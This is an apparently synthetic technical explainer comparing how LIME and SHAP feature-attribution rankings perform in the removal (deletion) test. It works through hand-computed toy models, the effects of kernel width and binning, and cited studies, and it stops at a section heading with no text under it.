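# Testing feature-attribution explanations by removing the top-k features: how LIME and SHAP compare as k grows

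## What the removal test measures and how LIME and SHAP rank features

Feature attribution explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. The model takes in a list of features, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and returns a number. An attribution method scores each feature by how much it contributed to that number. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) are two of the best-known methods. In their general form, both feed altered inputs to the model and observe its outputs, so neither depends on how the model works inside.

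Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order). Nobody has the true ranking to check them against, so a common alternative is the removal test, or deletion test. It replaces the values of the k highest-ranked features with something neutral, runs the model again and measures how far the prediction moves. If the top-ranked features are the ones that drive the prediction, it should move a lot even when k is small.

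The running example is a loan decision with invented numbers. A bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.50. The model's estimate for one applicant is 0.70. It uses four features, and an attribution method gives existing debt a score of +0.30, missed payments +0.15, years in the current job +0.05, and income −0.10. The sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the estimate. The scores add up to 0.40, which is the difference between this applicant's estimate and the model's output of 0.30 for a typical applicant. SHAP's theory guarantees that the scores add up to this difference, but LIME has no such guarantee.

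### Soundness, completeness and plausibility

An explanation is sound if it is true of the model, whether or not the model is right about the world. If the bank's model is absurd, a sound explanation of it will look absurd too. In a sound ranking, the top features are ones the model's output depends on. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), a checklist for assessing explanation methods, similarly defines soundness as truthfulness with respect to the underlying model.

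Completeness is about coverage. Sokol and Flach mean by it how far an explanation carries over to similar cases. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, define both properties for the features of an input. On their definition, soundness is the share of the total attribution that falls on features carrying information the model uses, and completeness is the share of that information which the attributed features cover. Suppose the bank's model also receives the applicant's postcode and ignores it. An explanation that names only existing debt contains nothing false, but it leaves out three features. One that names all four and gives a fifth of its total score to the postcode is complete, with a soundness of 0.8. (Sarpong and Commey use "completeness" for something else again, the rule that the scores must sum to the prediction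 minus a baseline.)

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what people expect, but it can be plausible without being sound. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a classifier that labels a photograph "car" because it has picked up on the road. An evaluation that rewards explanations for pointing inside a hand-drawn box around the car will penalize the one that correctly points to the road. In a real experiment reported in the LIME paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The LIME explanation highlighted the snow, which is a poor way to identify a wolf but was what the classifier relied on. The explanations were also useful, since 10 of 27 people trusted the classifier before seeing them and only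 3 did afterwards.

Terminology varies across this literature. Ribeiro and colleagues write "local fidelity" and "faithful" for what this report calls soundness near one input. Sokol and Flach treat soundness and completeness as two measures of fidelity, while Li and colleagues group the same two under faithfulness. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, use "local fidelity" more narrowly, for how well LIME-style linear models match the original model on artificial points near the input. They warn that this measure can favour LIME, because LIME fits its linear model to the same target.

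### LIME: a linear model fitted near one input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) assumes that even a complicated model may look roughly like a straight line or flat plane near a single input. The procedure has five steps.

1. Perturb the input. For a text this means deleting random subsets of its words, and for an image greying out random patches. For a table of numbers, Amparore and colleagues describe adding random noise to each value, scaled to how much that feature varies in the training data.
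2. Run the original model on every altered copy and keep the outputs.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that near copies count for more.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the altered features.
5. Read off the coefficients. These are the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that makes the weighted squared error smallest:

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

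Here f is the original model, x the input, z an altered copy, and σ a width that sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. The choice of σ can change the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of features with non-zero coefficients, at ten in their simulated experiments, to keep explanations short enough to read. A ten-feature explanation has no ranking past tenth place, so a removal test can't use it for k above ten. The sampling in step 1 is random, so two LIME runs on the same applicant can rank the features differently.

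Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models they had trained to use at most ten features for any one input, so the correct features were known. On book and DVD reviews, LIME recovered more than 90% of these features for both logistic regression and decision trees. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right features on simple models, but it doesn't show whether LIME ranks them in the right order, which matters for a removal test.

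### SHAP: an average over every order of adding features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the features are the members and the prediction is the winnings. If features are added one at a time, starting from none, each addition changes the output by an amount that depends on which features are already present. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

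*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, includes a simple example. A sickness score is 0 with no symptoms, 5 with either fever or cough alone, and 2 with both. For a patient with both, if fever is added first, it raises the score by 5, and cough then lowers it from 5 to 2, a change of −3. If cough is added first, the two changes swap. SHAP averages each symptom's change over the two orders, so each gets an attribution of (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two attributions sum to the score of 2.

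For d features the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

where N is the set of all features and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before feature i. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only this one has three properties together:

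- the scores sum to the prediction (local accuracy);
- a feature missing from the input gets zero (missingness);
- a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more or the same in every combination (consistency).

They also asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide the credit in this example and one other, and the answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. The participants were responding to a rule they had been told, so the study mostly measures what people consider a fair division and is weak evidence about soundness.

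Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so computing v(S) requires substitute values for the features outside S. The usual approach is to fill in a background value, such as the feature's average in the training data, or to average the model's outputs over many background rows. One could instead average only over people who resemble the applicant in the features that are present. Sarpong and Commey note that the two averages give the same Shapley values only when the features are independent. Two analysts who use SHAP on the same prediction can therefore get different rankings.

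The formula also needs the output for every subset of features, which is 16 subsets for the loan model and more than a million for a model with 20 features. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, turns the calculation into a weighted linear regression much like LIME's. It switches random subsets of features off, runs the model, and fits a linear model to the results. Where LIME's weights depend on a chosen distance and width, Lundberg and Lee derive the one set of weights that makes the regression return Shapley values:

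$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

With four features, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 1/4 to each subset that keeps one or three features and 1/8 to each subset that keeps two. It gives the full and empty sets infinite weight, which in practice forces the scores to sum correctly. Kernel SHAP therefore weights inputs with nearly everything removed as heavily as inputs with nearly everything intact, whereas LIME gives most weight to the nearly intact ones. Kernel SHAP is exact if it covers every subset. According to Amparore and colleagues, the official software uses at most 2d + 2,048 subsets by default, where d is the number of features, so with more than 11 features it works from a sample and its ranking is an estimate.

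Other versions of SHAP use the structure of one type of model. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists LinearSHAP for linear models, TreeSHAP for models built from decision trees and DeepSHAP for neural networks. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes TreeSHAP as a later extension of the original work. TreeSHAP follows the branches of the trees to compute Shapley values exactly, without sampling noise, but the values still depend on what "absent" is taken to mean. It is worth checking which version a published comparison used when it reports a result for "SHAP".

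### The removal test, step by step

Given a model f, an input x with d features, and an attribution for that input, the test goes as follows.

1. Sort the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the values of the top k with a replacement value, such as zero, the training mean, a random draw from the data or, for text, a mask token. Leave the other features alone.
3. Run the model on the altered input, written $x^{(k)}$, and compute the prediction change:

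$$D(k)=f(x)-f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr)$$

4. Repeat for each k up to some maximum, and for many inputs.
5. Do the same with the features in random order, averaged over many shuffles.

The removal curve plots D(k) against k. The table shows one for the refused applicant, next to the curve from a single shuffle. All the outputs are invented.

| k | Replaced, by attribution | Output | D(k) | Replaced, shuffled | Output | D(k) |
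|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0.70 | 0.00 | nothing | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 1 | existing debt | 0.45 | 0.25 | income | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| 2 | + missed payments | 0.32 | 0.38 | + years in job | 0.74 | −0.04 |
| 3 | + years in job | 0.28 | 0.42 | + missed payments | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 4 | + income | 0.30 | 0.40 | + existing debt | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Both curves start at 0 and end at 0.40. With fixed replacement values, they must end at the same value because the removal order makes no difference once all d features are gone. Any gap between the curves for two rankings therefore appears at intermediate values of k and closes by k = d, so a comparison at a single k shows the gap at only one point.

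The random order serves as a baseline, because replacing almost any feature changes most models' outputs a little, and replacing half the input usually changes them a lot. A large D(k) therefore means little unless it is compared with the D(k) of a random ranking at the same k.

Researchers summarize the curves with measures such as the area score and the flip rate. The area score is a single number for a whole curve, usually the average of D(k) over the values of k tested. For k = 1 to 4, it is 0.36 for the attribution order in the table and 0.11 for the shuffle. The flip rate is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes. The applicant above flips from "refuse" to "accept" at k = 1 in the attribution order, but only at k = 4 in the shuffled order. Flip rates are easy to read but crude, since a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip while a much larger fall from 0.70 to 0.51 does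 not.

Researchers also have to choose between the signed change D(k) and the absolute change |D(k)|, which can lead to opposite conclusions. In the sickness score example, fever has a SHAP score of +1 for a patient with both symptoms, yet removing it raises the output from 2 to 5. The signed change of −3 suggests that the ranking failed, while the absolute change of 3 suggests that it succeeded. Averaging over many inputs also makes signed changes in opposite directions cancel, which doesn't happen with absolute changes.

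An online catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, covers many variants of the removal test. Some studies remove a fixed number of features at once, and others remove them one by one. Some divide the change in output by the original output, and others record the loss of accuracy on the true labels, which also depends on whether the model was right to begin with. Many also run the test in reverse, removing the lowest-ranked features first. The prediction should then hardly change, and the catalogue lists this version as a check on completeness.

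### Which ranking goes into the test

LIME and SHAP each rank the features separately for every input, but people often merge these rankings into one for a whole dataset. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues score each word by summing its absolute LIME weights over all documents and taking the square root. With SHAP, people usually take the mean of each feature's absolute values over the dataset. Removing the same k features from every input tests the merged ranking, which can differ from the ranking for a single input. Income may be the most important feature across all of a bank's customers but have little to do with the refusal of one applicant with heavy debts. A merged ranking could do badly in the test even if each individual explanation behind it was sound.

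The ranking also depends on whether features are sorted by signed or absolute score. In signed order, the applicant's features are debt, missed payments, years in job, income. In absolute order, the last two swap because −0.10 is larger in size than +0.05. If the output is 0.34 with debt, missed payments and income replaced, D(3) is 0.36 in the absolute order and 0.42 in the signed order, even though the attribution is the same. Signed order suits signed change, since both concern what pushed the estimate up, and absolute order suits absolute change.

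*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of sorting rule can distort results in a related test, which retrains the model after each removal. Under signed order, features with large negative scores stay in the input until the end, and the retrained model can learn from them, which makes the explanation appear worse than it is. The ordinary test does not retrain the model, but comparing LIME sorted one way with SHAP sorted the other would still partly compare the sorting rules.

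### Early forms of the test

The test grew up around image classifiers. Bach and colleagues flipped pixels of simple black-and-white images in 2015, and Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to colour photographs by disturbing whole regions, most relevant first. Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

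$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Bigl\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}D(k)\Bigr\rangle$$

where L is the number of removal steps and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. This is the area score with k = 0 included. On three large image collections, a method called layer-wise relevance propagation came out ahead of two rivals. Bach had led the work that proposed that method and was also an author of the evaluation, a pattern that recurs in this literature.

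The paper that introduced SHAP compared it with LIME in a removal test. Lundberg and Lee used each method's scores for a network that reads handwritten digits to choose 20% of the pixels to mask, aiming to turn an 8 into a 3. They measured the change in log-odds (a rescaled probability) between the two digits. They gave both methods 50,000 samples and modified LIME to work on single pixels to improve its performance. SHAP did better, but the test used only 20 random images and one value of k, so it doesn't show what happens when k is smaller or larger.

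Petsiuk and colleagues named the test "deletion" in 2018. They plot the probability of the predicted class as they remove pixels and take the area under that curve. Lower scores are better, whereas higher scores are better for AOPC. The average remaining probability equals the original probability minus the average of D(k), so the two measures rank any two methods in the same order when the inputs and removal steps are the same. Petsiuk and colleagues added a companion test, insertion, which starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the most important pixels first.

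### From a removal curve to soundness

To get from "SHAP's curve rises faster than LIME's" to "SHAP's ranking is sounder" takes an argument with three premises.

1. A sound ranking puts first the features that the model relies on most for this prediction.
2. Replacing a feature takes away that feature and nothing else.
3. A larger change at small k therefore indicates a sounder ranking.

Li and colleagues expect that, with a good method, the predicted probability will fall steeply at first and then plateau.

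The phrase "relies on" in premise 1 is a problem because a model can rely on two features jointly so that removing either one alone doesn't change the output. Ribeiro and colleagues ran into this with a baseline that built its explanations by repeatedly removing the feature that contributed most to the predicted class. On decision trees, the baseline recovered far fewer of the truly used features than LIME did, because changing one feature at a time often had no effect on the output. D(1) can therefore be small because the ranking is bad, or because the ranking is good but another feature keeps the model's output the same.

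Even where the premise holds, the test measures only how a method orders the features. Li and colleagues compare the attributions (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100) for the same three features. Only the second makes the last feature overwhelmingly important, but both give the same removal order and the same curve. A method can therefore pass the test even when the sizes of its scores are badly wrong.

Critics attack premise 2 most. An applicant with average debt and many missed payments may resemble nobody in the training data, and the model's output can then change because the input is unusual.

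Cai and colleagues point to Wang and Wang (2024), who searched directly for the removal sequence that changes the prediction most. Such a sequence scores very well on the removal test, but it reflects the search more than how the model handled the original input. A higher curve is therefore some evidence that a ranking is sound, but even the highest possible curve would not prove it.

LIME and SHAP also define importance differently. Amparore and colleagues explain that a feature is important in LIME if small variations around its present value change the output, and important in SHAP if the output changes between a background value and the present one. If the bank's model treats all incomes above some level alike and the applicant earns well above it, changing that income slightly has no effect, but replacing it with a much lower average changes the estimate a good deal. In such a case SHAP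 can rank income high while LIME ranks it low, and a removal test that fills in the average will favor SHAP's ranking.

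## Three small models worked by hand

With two or three features, we can compute LIME, SHAP and the removal curve exactly, without sampling noise, so any gap between the methods comes from how they define importance. In the three invented models below, we remove a feature by setting it to 0 and sort features by signed score. For models A and B, we use the form of LIME used for texts and images, which keeps some features and removes the rest. For model C, we use LIME's versions for tables.

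### Two rules about removal curves

The first rule is that D(k) depends only on which features are in the top k. Replacing existing debt and then missed payments produces the same altered input as replacing them in the opposite order. In *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024) treat the top features as an unordered set when defining the deletion score. If LIME and SHAP pick the same ten features, they tie at k = 10 even if they rank them differently.

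The other rule, which the loan example already showed, is that D(0) and D(d) are the same for every full ranking that uses the same replacement values. Any gap between LIME and SHAP must therefore close by k = d. If the replacements are drawn at random, the values at k = d agree only on average.

At k = 1 the test measures the top feature's leave-one-out effect, which is the change in output when only that feature is replaced. A ranking gets the highest possible score here if it puts the feature with the largest leave-one-out effect first. At k = d − 1 every feature except the lowest-ranked has been replaced, so D(d − 1) depends only on which feature is ranked last. A ranking can do well at k = 1 and badly at k = d − 1, or the reverse.

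Many evaluations stop long before k = d. Yoshikawa and Iwata mention image studies that stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. The stopping point can affect which method wins, as Model A shows.

### Model A: two redundant features

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=6\max(x_1,x_2)+2x_3$$

The input is (1, 1, 1) and the output is 8. Features x1 and x2 are redundant, since either one alone supplies the full 6. A bank might have such a pair if it received an applicant's debt from two credit agencies and used the higher figure. As long as x1 or x2 remains, the output is 8 with x3 and 6 without it. If only x3 remains, the output is 2.

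For SHAP, x1 adds 6 if it comes before x2 and nothing if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of all orders, so x1 scores 3, and so does x2. Feature x3 always adds 2. The scores 3, 3 and 2 sum to the output of 8. The ranking is x1, x2, x3, though it makes no difference which of the tied features goes first.

LIME's kernel can be so narrow that only the intact input and copies missing one feature influence the fit. Removing x1 alone changes nothing because x2 still supplies the 6, and the same holds for removing x2 alone. LIME's scores for x1, x2 and x3 are therefore the leave-one-out effects, 0, 0 and 2, and its ranking is x3, x1, x2.

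| k | D(k), SHAP | D(k), narrow LIME | D(k), random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Area score | 4.67 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The random-order column averages over all six possible orders. LIME leads at k = 1, SHAP leads at k = 2, and they meet at k = 3, so which method a study would find sounder depends on whether it removed one feature or two. At k = 1 SHAP does worse than a random order, although its scores are exact and both of its top features affect the model's output.

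No single ranking is best at both values of k. A ranking has to start with x3 to get 2 at k = 1, but has to leave x3 until last to get 6 at k = 2. The area score doesn't show this conflict, and here it gives narrow LIME the same score as shuffling, even though narrow LIME did better at k = 1.

### How the kernel width changes LIME's ranking

The scores 0, 0 and 2 are a limiting case. Suppose LIME gives a copy with r removed features the weight

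$$\exp(-r/s^2)$$

where s is the kernel width. Each removal multiplies the weight by the same factor, exp(−1/s²). LIME draws its masks (the patterns of kept and removed features) uniformly, so the weighted regression is equivalent to an unweighted one on masks that keep each feature independently with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/s^2}}$$

Tan, Tian and Li (2023) prove this equivalence in *GLIME*. With a narrow kernel, p is close to 1, so most masks remove almost nothing. As the kernel widens, p falls towards 1/2.

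When features are kept independently, a feature's regression coefficient is the average output with it minus the average output without it. If x1 is present, the first term of Model A is 6. If x1 is absent, that term is 6 only when x2 is present, so its average is 6p. The x3 term averages 2p in both cases and cancels. LIME's coefficient for x1 is therefore

$$6-6p=6(1-p)$$

and x2 gets the same. The coefficient of x3 is 2 at any width. LIME's order changes where 6(1 − p) = 2, which means p = 2/3, exp(−1/s²) = 1/2 and s = 1/√(ln 2), or about 1.20.

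| Width s | p | LIME score of x1 and x2 | LIME score of x3 | Top of the ranking | D(1), D(2), D(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 2 | x3 | 2, 2, 8 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 1.61 | 2 | x3 | 2, 2, 8 |
| 2.0 | 0.56 | 2.63 | 2 | x1 and x2 | 0, 6, 8 |
| very large | 0.50 | 3.00 | 2 | x1 and x2 | 0, 6, 8 |

Above a width of 1.20, LIME has SHAP's ranking and SHAP's curve. Nothing about the model or the input has changed. (The calculation assumes that the regression has an intercept. Without one, the narrow limit gives 2, 2 and 4, which is the same order as 0, 0 and 2.)

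The same reasoning gives LIME's coefficient for any model, again with no penalty on the size of the coefficients:

$$c_i(p)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p^{|S|}(1-p)^{d-1-|S|}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here v(S) is the output with only the features in S in place, as in the Shapley formula. This quantity is called the weighted Banzhaf value in game theory, and *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) also uses that name for the result of such a regression. At p = 1/2 it is the ordinary Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's effect equally over all subsets of the other features. As p approaches 1, the weight shifts to the subset containing all the other features, so the value approaches the leave-one-out effect. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) states more generally that LIME's regression can return Shapley values, Banzhaf values or the effects of removing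 single features, depending on the weights.

SHAP fits into the same picture. If c_i(p) is averaged evenly over every p from 0 to 1, the result is exactly the Shapley value, because

$$\int_0^1 p^{|S|}(1-p)^{d-1-|S|}\,dp=\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}$$

and the right-hand side is the weight in SHAP's formula. In Model A the average of 6(1 − p) is indeed 3. LIME uses a single p between 1/2 and 1, whereas SHAP covers the whole range.

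Features interact when the effect of removing one depends on which others are present. If a model's features interact only in pairs, c_i(p) is a straight line in p, so its average over the whole range equals its value at the midpoint, 1/2. LIME with a very wide kernel then gives exactly the same scores as SHAP. Models A and B are both of this kind.

### Is LIME narrow or wide in practice?

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives a default width for tables, which is s = √(1.5d) in the notation used here. With three features, the width is 2.12, which would give x1 a score of 2.67 on Model A's masks. Amparore and colleagues give a slightly different formula, which yields a width of 1.30 and a score of 2.14. Both results are above the switching point, so at default widths LIME would rank Model A's features as SHAP does.

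For images, published accounts of the default conflict. Tan and colleagues use the weight formula above with a width of 0.25. For an image with 20 segments, a copy with half of them removed then has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) instead describes the default in LIME's public code as

$$w(S)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{|S|/d}\bigr)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

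with σ² = 0.25 for images, which gives the same copy a weight of about 0.71. On this second account LIME is close to the wide limit. The paper compared the two sets of formulas numerically for 10, 15, 20 and 25 features, and found LIME's default settings for images, text and tables all very near the Banzhaf value. It found the leave-one-out limit only for much narrower kernels, and it shows that limit numerically without proving it. Under the simpler weight formula, the limit follows directly from c_i(p).

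I would not read much into a comparison that reports a narrow-kernel LIME without saying how it measured distance.

 A width of 0.25 can mean either of these two very different settings.

Very narrow kernels can also make LIME's explanations unstable. If LIME samples masks for a 20-segment image uniformly, only about 2 in 100,000 keep at least 19 segments, and at a width of 0.25 those are almost the only copies with any influence. Tan and colleagues ran LIME twice on one photograph with 16,384 samples per run, and the overlap between the two explanations was below 0.4 on a scale where 1 means identical. They trace the instability to a penalty that LIME puts on large coefficients. When the sample weights are tiny, the penalty dominates and pulls every score towards zero, so the order of the scores is largely random. Garreau and von Luxburg found that the penalty made virtually no difference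 with 5,000 samples and the default width for tables.

### Model B: two features that only work together

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=6x_1x_2+4x_3$$

The input is again (1, 1, 1), and the output is 10. A bank might, for example, add 6 points of risk only for applicants who have both high debt and an insecure job, and 4 points for missed payments regardless of the other two. Removing either x1 or x2 removes all 6 points of the joint term.

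In SHAP, x1 contributes 6 if it is added after x2 and nothing if it is added before, so x1 and x2 get 3 each. x3 gets 4 and ranks first. Narrow LIME gives the leave-one-out effects, which are 6, 6 and 4, so it ranks x3 last. Its scores sum to 16, although the output is only 10, because it counts the joint term once for x1 and again for x2.

| k | SHAP: x3, x1, x2 | Narrow LIME: x1, x2, x3 | Order x1, x3, x2 | Random order |
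|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8.67 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Area score | 8.00 | 7.33 | 8.67 | 8.00 |

The curves cross again, with LIME ahead at k = 1 and SHAP ahead at k = 2. LIME ranks x1 first, and removing it eliminates the joint term, so removing x2 next has no effect. With SHAP's ranking, removing x3 first lowers the output by 4 points, and the next removal lowers it by the other 6. On the area score, SHAP only ties with a random order, and narrow LIME does worse than random.

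The order x1, x3, x2 is at least as good as both methods' rankings at every k, but neither method can produce it except through a tie or sampling noise. The model treats x1 and x2 identically, so SHAP and LIME each give them equal scores, and x3 cannot rank between them. Changing the kernel width doesn't help. LIME's coefficient for x1 is 6p, which falls below 4 at the same width as before, about 1.20, and LIME's ranking then switches directly to SHAP's.

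A search for the most damaging removal order, like Wang and Wang's, would find x1, x3, x2. That order is misleading as an explanation because it ranks one of two interchangeable features first and the other last. The Shapley order provably gives the best removal curve for some classes of model, as the next section explains, but Model B doesn't belong to any of them.

It would be wrong to conclude that LIME always leads early and SHAP later. Consider a joint term with three features:

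$$f=12x_1x_2x_3+3.5x_4$$

With every feature at 1, SHAP splits the 12 equally, so x1, x2 and x3 score 4 each, ahead of x4 at 3.5. LIME with a very wide kernel gives the first three only 3 each, because for each of them the other two are both present in just a quarter of the masks, so it ranks x4 first. For k = 1 to 4, SHAP's curve is 12, 12, 12, 15.5, and LIME's is 3.5, 15.5, 15.5, 15.5. This time SHAP leads at k = 1 and LIME at k = 2 and 3. The kernel width and the type of interaction together determine which method leads at a given k.

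### Model C: slope against contribution

$$f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+x_2$$

The input is (0.2, 2) and the output is 2.6. Both features are standardised (rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data), so setting a feature to 0 replaces it with its average. The applicant is slightly above average on x1 and far above average on x2.

This model has no interactions, so the explanation given for Models A and B doesn't apply. SHAP scores each feature by multiplying its slope by its distance from the average. That gives 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 for x1 and 1 × 2 = 2 for x2, so x2 is removed first.

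In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) study a simplified form of LIME for tabular data. It adds Gaussian noise to the input values, weights all samples equally and uses no regularisation penalty. They prove that its expected scores equal the model's slopes averaged over the neighbourhood of the input. Model C has the same slopes everywhere, so LIME gives scores of 3 and 1 and ranks x1 first.

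| k | D(k), SHAP | D(k), LIME with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

SHAP scores much better than LIME at k = 1, but LIME's explanation is not wrong, because a small change in x1 moves the output three times as much as the same change in x2. If removing a feature meant lowering it by 0.1, D(1) would be 0.3 for LIME's ranking and 0.1 for SHAP's. Replacing a feature with its average instead measures the feature's contribution, which is what SHAP reports.

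For a linear model, either method's scores are easy to convert into the other's. Multiplying LIME's slopes by the features' distances from the average gives SHAP's scores, 0.6 and 2. Amparore and colleagues instead divide each SHAP score by the feature's distance from its background value, which here gives LIME's slopes, 3 and 1. After either conversion, the two methods rank the features identically, so there is no gap between them.

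### What LIME's default binning does to Model C

By default, LIME's software for tables doesn't rank by slope. Garreau and von Luxburg describe what it does instead.

1. Split each column into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data.
2. For each artificial copy, pick a bin at random for every feature and draw a value from within it.
3. Record a 1 for each feature whose value falls in the same bin as the original input, and a 0 otherwise.
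4. Fit the weighted linear model to these ones and zeros.

The coefficient now describes the effect of being in one bin compared with being elsewhere. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an early theoretical analysis of LIME, observes that binning loses the obvious link with the slope. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg derive the large-sample score exactly:

$$\text{score}_j=\text{slope}_j\times\bigl(\text{mean of the input's own bin}-\text{average of the other bins' means}\bigr)$$

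This formula does not depend on the kernel width. If both features in Model C follow a standard normal distribution, the average values that LIME draws from the four bins are about −1.38, −0.33, 0.33 and 1.38. x1 = 0.2 falls in the third bin, whose mean is 0.44 above the average of the other three, so x1 scores 3 × 0.44, or about 1.3. x2 = 2 falls in the top bin, whose mean is 1.84 above the average of the other three, so x2 scores about 1.8. Default LIME therefore ranks x2 first, and its removal curve is 2, 2.6, the same as SHAP's.

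Whether LIME and SHAP agree depends on the input. A second applicant at (0.6, 1.5) falls in the same two bins as the first, because the third bin ends at about 0.67. Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME gives the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, to any two inputs that share all their bins. LIME therefore still puts x2 first. SHAP's scores are now 1.8 and 1.5, so it puts x1 first and leads at k = 1 by 1.8 to 1.5. LIME with noise instead of bins would also put x1 first, so binning causes this disagreement, although it removed the one for the first applicant.

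The number of bins matters too. With five, x1 = 0.2 falls in the middle bin, which runs from about −0.25 to 0.25. The average of x1 is 0 both in that bin and across the other four, so x1 scores 0 however steep its slope. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model of ten features, where going from four bins to five pushed every LIME coefficient close to zero for an input near the middle of the data. LIME's results in a removal test on tabular data can therefore depend on a setting that many users never change.

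### Phone prices: a tie at every k

Attribution methods with different definitions can still rank features the same way. Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, fitted a linear model to the log price of 807 mobile phones, using seven standardised characteristics. The fitting procedure set the coefficients for memory (RAM) and screen size to zero. The table shows the other five characteristics, with each method's average absolute scores rescaled to sum to 1.

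| Feature | Coefficient | SHAP share | LIME share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer rating | 0.706 | 0.425 | 0.382 |
| Storage | 0.516 | 0.259 | 0.280 |
| Battery | 0.314 | 0.172 | 0.170 |
| Primary camera | −0.274 | 0.126 | 0.148 |
| Front camera | −0.035 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

LIME's shares are almost exactly the coefficients' shares of their total absolute value. The rating coefficient, for example, makes up 0.383 of that total. LIME is evidently measuring slope here, as the version with noise does in Model C, while SHAP also reflects how far phones typically lie from the average. The two methods give different scores but rank the features in the same order.

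Delbianco and Tohmé then set features to their baseline values one after another and averaged the absolute change in the prediction over all steps and 150 phones. SHAP and LIME both scored 0.980, while 20 random orders averaged 0.666. The two methods had to tie because they ranked the features identically, so their top k features were the same at every k. The gap over random order is good evidence that the shared ranking reflects the model, but it can't show which method is better.

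These are merged rankings, so the two methods could still differ on a single phone. If a phone had a nearly average rating and an unusually large battery, ranking by slope would put the rating first, but ranking by contribution could put the battery first, as in Model C.

The test depends only on the order of the features, so it can't detect a fault that Delbianco and Tohmé found in both sets of shares. Their criterion, from cooperative game theory, is that no group of features should receive less credit than it could account for by itself. By that standard the primary camera's share should lie between 0.045 and 0.089, so SHAP's 0.126 and LIME's 0.148 are both too high. Correcting the share to any value in that range would leave the camera in fourth place and the removal score at 0.980.

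## House prices and particle collisions: a test carried through to the last feature

The phone-price model was linear, and LIME and SHAP ranked its features identically. The two rankings can differ more on neural networks. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2023) tested six attribution methods, including Kernel SHAP and LIME, on two networks. One predicts house prices, and the other predicts a mass from measurements of two electrons in a particle collision. Each test removed features one at a time until none of the original values remained. The 2023 journal version has the same main results as the version first posted in May 2022.

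In this test, the replacement values come from a second data point, x′. For example, a house's floor area is removed by replacing it with the floor area of another house. At k = d, all the first house's feature values have been replaced with the second's, so the attributions explain why the model prices the two houses differently.

### An area measured from a straight line

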